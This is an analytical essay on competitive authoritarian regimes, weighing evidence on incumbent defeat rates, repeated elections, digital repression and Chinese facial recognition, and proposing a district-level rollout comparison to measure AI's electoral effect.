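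Separate defeat rates for competitive and hegemonic regimes are harder to calculate, because the labels partly depend on the results. If the incumbent loses in a regime labeled hegemonic, where the winner was supposedly never in doubt, the label was probably wrong. When Levitsky and Way counted competitive authoritarian regimes in 2019, they left out Armenia, the Gambia, Malaysia and Ukraine, where power had recently changed hands. A defeat rate based on their list would therefore be too low.

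Other studies follow each regime until it ends, whether through an election, a coup or an uprising. *Party system institutionalization and the durability of competitive authoritarian regimes* (Kim, Bernhard and Hicken, 2024) covers 111 competitive authoritarian regimes. *Institutionalising electoral uncertainty and authoritarian regime survival* (Bernhard, Edgell and Lindberg, 2020) covers 262 authoritarian regimes of all kinds. Each annual rate in the table is the number of regimes that ended divided by the total years of observation.

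| Source | Cases | What happened | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hern and Jacob | 54 elections in democracies, 1995–2024 | Incumbent lost 22 | 41% of elections |
| Hern and Jacob | 51 elections in autocracies, 1995–2024 | Incumbent lost 8 | 16% of elections |
| Kim and colleagues | Competitive authoritarian regimes, 1945–2018 | 74 ended in 940 years of observation | 7.9% a year |
| Bernhard and colleagues | All authoritarian regimes, 1946–2010 | 208 ended in 4,232 years of observation | 4.9% a year |

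If these annual risks stayed constant, a competitive authoritarian regime would have a 44 per cent chance of lasting another ten years, compared with 60 per cent for authoritarian regimes in general. The true gap may be wider, because Kim and colleagues included only ruling parties that had won at least two elections in a row. Of the 74 competitive authoritarian regimes that ended, 50 gave way to another autocracy and 24 to a democracy.

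Carothers (2018) concludes in *The Surprising Instability of Competitive Authoritarianism* that instability is the norm for these regimes. Levitsky and Way's figures support him. Of the 35 countries that were competitive authoritarian in the early 1990s, only ten stayed that way continuously until 2019. Fifteen had become democracies, six had become democracies and then regressed, and four had become fully authoritarian. Rulers can also fall without the type of regime changing. Madagascar was on the 2019 list, but one of its presidents lost power in 2002 when the army refused to put down protests over a stolen election, and his successor fell in 2009 after army units mutinied.

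*The Global Incumbency Advantage* (Descamps, Marx and colleagues, 2026) measures how much winning one national election helps a party stay in power. It uses 2,709 elections since 1945 to compare parties that barely won with parties that barely lost. Luck decides many close elections, so the two groups should otherwise be similar. Six months after the winner's term was due to end, about 47 per cent of the narrow winners were in power, compared with 37 per cent of the narrow losers.

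The gap was 20 points in autocracies and 38 points after elections that V-Dem classed as not free and fair. Both gaps have grown since 1990, while the advantage in most democracies has not. But the method is less reliable in autocracies, because the narrow winners there were also more likely to have been in power before the election. This suggests that some incumbents rigged close results, so the 20-point gap may partly reflect the strength that let them do so. The growth since 1990 doesn't point to digital tools in particular either, because it spans more than three decades in which much else changed.

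Some of the advantage in autocracies comes from delaying or skipping elections. In the least democratic countries, 17 per cent of national elections were followed by a late election or none, compared with 2 per cent in the most democratic ones.

### Do repeated elections weaken a ruler?

Many political scientists think elections stabilise authoritarian rule, for instance by showing rivals that the ruler is strong. The opposing theory, "democratization by elections", holds that citizens, parties and officials learn democratic habits through repeated elections, even unfair ones. Lindberg found support for it in Africa, but he and his co-authors acknowledge in a later study that research on Latin America, the Middle East and the post-communist countries suggests Africa may be an exception.

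Bernhard and colleagues tried to reconcile the two theories by counting how many multi-party elections each regime had held in a row. For every year, they recorded whether the regime survived, became a democracy or gave way to another autocracy. They estimated how the chances of each outcome changed with each additional election, adjusting for income, economic growth, oil, state strength and civil society.

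In competitive regimes, the first three elections made a transition to democracy substantially more likely, and the risk to rulers then declined. These regimes became nearly as safe as hegemonic ones only after five or six elections. Hegemonic regimes also seemed to become safer with each election, but this result disappeared in several alternative versions of the analysis.

The risk could decline even if rulers never learned to manage elections, because weak regimes tend to fall first. Suppose 50 weak regimes each have a 50 per cent chance of falling at any election, and 50 strong ones each have a 5 per cent chance. At the first election, 27.5 per cent of the regimes fall. At the fourth, about 11 per cent of the remaining regimes fall, even though each regime's risk has stayed the same.

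A related problem is that weak regimes may be more likely to allow competitive elections in the first place. To check for this, Bernhard and colleagues used the strength of a country's party organisations to predict its number of competitive elections, and their main result held. The check assumes that party organisation affects a regime's survival only through the number of elections, which is doubtful because well-organised opposition parties are also better at winning them. Kim and colleagues found that democratisation became more likely when the ruling party lost seats while seats also shifted among established opposition parties, which suggests that the party system itself matters.

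Brownlee's *Portents of Pluralism*, which covers 158 regimes from 1975 to 2004, found a different result. Competitive authoritarian regimes were no more likely than others to lose power, but when they did, democracy was more likely to follow. The two studies may be compatible, because Brownlee's comparison averages early elections, which are riskier for incumbents, with safer later ones.

Few regimes reach the safer stage. The competitive and hegemonic regimes in Bernhard and colleagues' data had held only about two elections on average. Botswana was one of the rare cases with a long unbroken series of elections, and its ruling party still lost in 2024. Regime age complicates research on technology because older regimes have already survived their most dangerous elections and have also had more time to buy digital tools. A fair comparison therefore has to match regimes at the same stage.

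### Digital repression and survival

*The Digital Dictators* (Kendall-Taylor, Frantz and Wright, 2020) contains the best-known early finding on digital repression, which includes online censorship, surveillance and disinformation. Of 91 dictatorships that had lasted more than a year, 37 collapsed between 2000 and 2017. The survivors had used significantly more digital repression, on average, than those that fell. Dictatorships that used it also faced a lower risk of protest.

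The main threat to this conclusion is that strong states can afford more technology, and their governments also last longer without it. van Ham and Seim (2017) found that incumbents in electoral authoritarian regimes were less likely to lose power where the state was strong, since such states are better at manipulating elections, co-opting elites and repressing opponents. Levitsky and Way describe a weak state, Kyrgyzstan, where a few thousand lightly armed protesters overwhelmed the police and toppled President Bakiyev in 2010. A government with police that weak probably couldn't run a national surveillance system either.

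The table shows how large the resulting error can be. It uses 100 invented regimes and assumes the technology has no effect.

| | Bought the technology | Fell within ten years | Did not buy it | Fell within ten years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong states | 40 | 8 (20%) | 10 | 2 (20%) |
| Weak states | 10 | 6 (60%) | 40 | 24 (60%) |
| All | 50 | 14 (28%) | 50 | 26 (52%) |

Governments that buy digital tools fall about half as often as the others, but only because most of them are strong states. Comparing states of similar strength removes the difference. Researchers try to control for state strength, but their measures of it are rough, so some of the error is likely to remain.

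Comparing regimes from different years can mislead in a similar way. A dictatorship that collapsed in 2003 could not have bought the tools of 2017, so survivors will tend to have higher average levels of digital repression even if it doesn't help them survive. Comparing regimes within the same year avoids this problem. Kendall-Taylor and her co-authors also report that the typical dictatorship has lasted nearly 25 years since 2000, up from about ten between 1946 and 2000. But Western pressure for democracy weakened over the same period, as Levitsky and Way point out, while China and Russia gave authoritarian governments another source of support.

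Other errors may make useful tools look ineffective. If governments buy surveillance tools when they feel threatened, the buyers will include many regimes that were already in danger of losing power.

V-Dem's Digital Society data allow more careful comparisons. Country experts rate practices such as internet filtering, shutdowns and social media monitoring for each year since 2000. For filtering and shutdowns, they rate a government's capacity separately from its actual use. Researchers can therefore test whether survival is associated with censorship itself or just with the capacity to censor. They can also compare a country with itself over time, which removes lasting differences between strong and weak states. This doesn't separate the effects of changes that happen together, such as a government hiring more police in the year it starts monitoring social media. Experts may also give harsher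 ratings to governments they already know to be secure.

Hern and Jacob's results suggest one way digital tools could help incumbents win elections. Incumbents were more likely to lose after visible repression, such as jailing opposition leaders or closing media outlets, mainly in democracies. Subtler measures, such as changes to media ownership rules, are harder for voters to recognise. Much digital surveillance is also hard to see, so it might provoke less backlash. Hern and Jacob did not test this, and their estimates do not control for other differences between the elections.

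### Facial recognition and unrest in China

The most direct evidence on AI comes from comparing places within one country, China. *AI-tocracy* (Beraja, Kao and colleagues, 2023) matched police purchases of facial recognition with records of more than 9,000 incidents of unrest there between 2014 and 2020. Local authorities bought more of the technology after unrest in their area.

To test whether facial recognition suppressed protest, Beraja and colleagues used the weather, which affects protests but which no government controls. Good weather normally increases protest, but it did so less where the police had already bought more facial recognition, which suggests that the technology worked.

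Every locality has the same national government, so this design avoids many of the differences that make countries hard to compare. But localities that bought more facial recognition may also have had more capable police. The records of unrest came from news reports, so better censorship could be mistaken for fewer protests.

China is also weak evidence about elections because it has no competitive national ones, and the study measured unrest rather than votes. People who are afraid to protest may be just as angry as before, and in a hybrid regime with a secret ballot they could still vote against the government. The findings are more relevant to what happens after an incumbent bans a popular candidate or falsifies a count, when opponents have to protest in public to resist.

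In a second study, *Exporting the Surveillance State via Trade in AI*, Beraja and colleagues found that autocracies and weak democracies were more likely than other countries to import facial recognition from China, especially in years of domestic unrest. This shows that governments other than China's want the technology when they feel threatened, but it doesn't show that the technology keeps them in office.

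### Where digital control works and where it does not

In *AI is neither the autocrat’s silver bullet nor democracy’s death sentence*, Carrozza, Bruni and colleagues (2026), who work with the Peace Research Institute Oslo (PRIO), judge that surveillance has made it much harder for dissidents to organise anonymously. Their most extreme example is Xinjiang, where the Chinese authorities combine biometric data, phone tracking and AI risk scores to monitor the Uyghur population. They also think China has become better at shaping what people read, as well as blocking what it doesn't want them to see.

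Digital control has worked less well against grievances people experience directly, such as unpaid wages, seized land and pollution. Protests against pandemic lockdowns spread across China in 2022 despite heavy censorship, and some participants openly criticised the national leadership. The China Dissent Monitor, cited by Carrozza and colleagues, has recorded a continuing rise in public dissent.

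That rise does not contradict Beraja and colleagues' findings. Protest can increase nationally while facial recognition reduces it in the places that have the technology, and protest might have increased faster without it. Carrozza and colleagues accept that surveillance may be suppressing some dissent.

Carrozza and colleagues see the greatest danger in semi-democratic and hybrid regimes. China built its system over decades, but other governments can now buy ready-made packages of cameras and software, and the governments of Sri Lanka, the Philippines and Indonesia are among those they name as interested. This is a reasoned forecast in a commentary, which does not compare governments that bought the tools with governments that did not. Their account of China also gives a reason to doubt the forecast, because control there depends on neighbourhood committees, local officials and community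 police stations, which a government does not get by buying the cameras.

If an incumbent loses, the winner may inherit the cameras and databases the old government bought, so a surveillance system can favour whoever holds office without entrenching any one party.

### A comparison that could isolate AI

No cross-national dataset yet isolates the effect of AI on elections. Existing measures cover filtering, monitoring or equipment purchases, but rarely whether a government used predictive software or what it used it for. Governments often keep such uses secret and adopt AI alongside new cameras, databases and police units, which makes the effect of AI hard to separate from theirs.

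Elections are also too infrequent for researchers to detect AI's effect soon. Suppose incumbents in electoral autocracies normally lose 16 per cent of elections, as in Hern and Jacob's data, and AI halves that to 8 per cent. To have an 80 per cent chance of detecting even this large effect at the usual level of statistical significance, researchers would need about 255 elections with AI and 255 without. If the world's 57 electoral autocracies each voted every five years, they would take about 45 years to hold all 510.

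A comparison within one country could give an answer sooner. Suppose a hybrid regime already has cameras in every district and adds facial recognition software in stages. Researchers could compare the districts that get the software early with those still waiting. All the districts would have cameras and the same president, courts and television, so the main difference would be the AI. The order of the rollout would have to depend on something unrelated to politics, such as a lottery or the schedule for laying cables. If the government started with opposition strongholds, the early and late districts would already differ politically.

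Researchers could then measure whether fewer people attended rallies, stood as candidates or served as election observers, and whether the opposition lost votes. They would need party witnesses' copies of the local results, because a fall in the official opposition vote might only reflect more fraud. Moscow had a suitable mix of cameras in 2017, when only a small share had facial recognition software, but its official results have since become too unreliable for such a test.

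Even a good comparison between districts with and without facial recognition software could underestimate its effect. If people believe that every camera can recognise them, the software may also frighten voters in districts that don't have it yet, and the two groups of districts will look alike.
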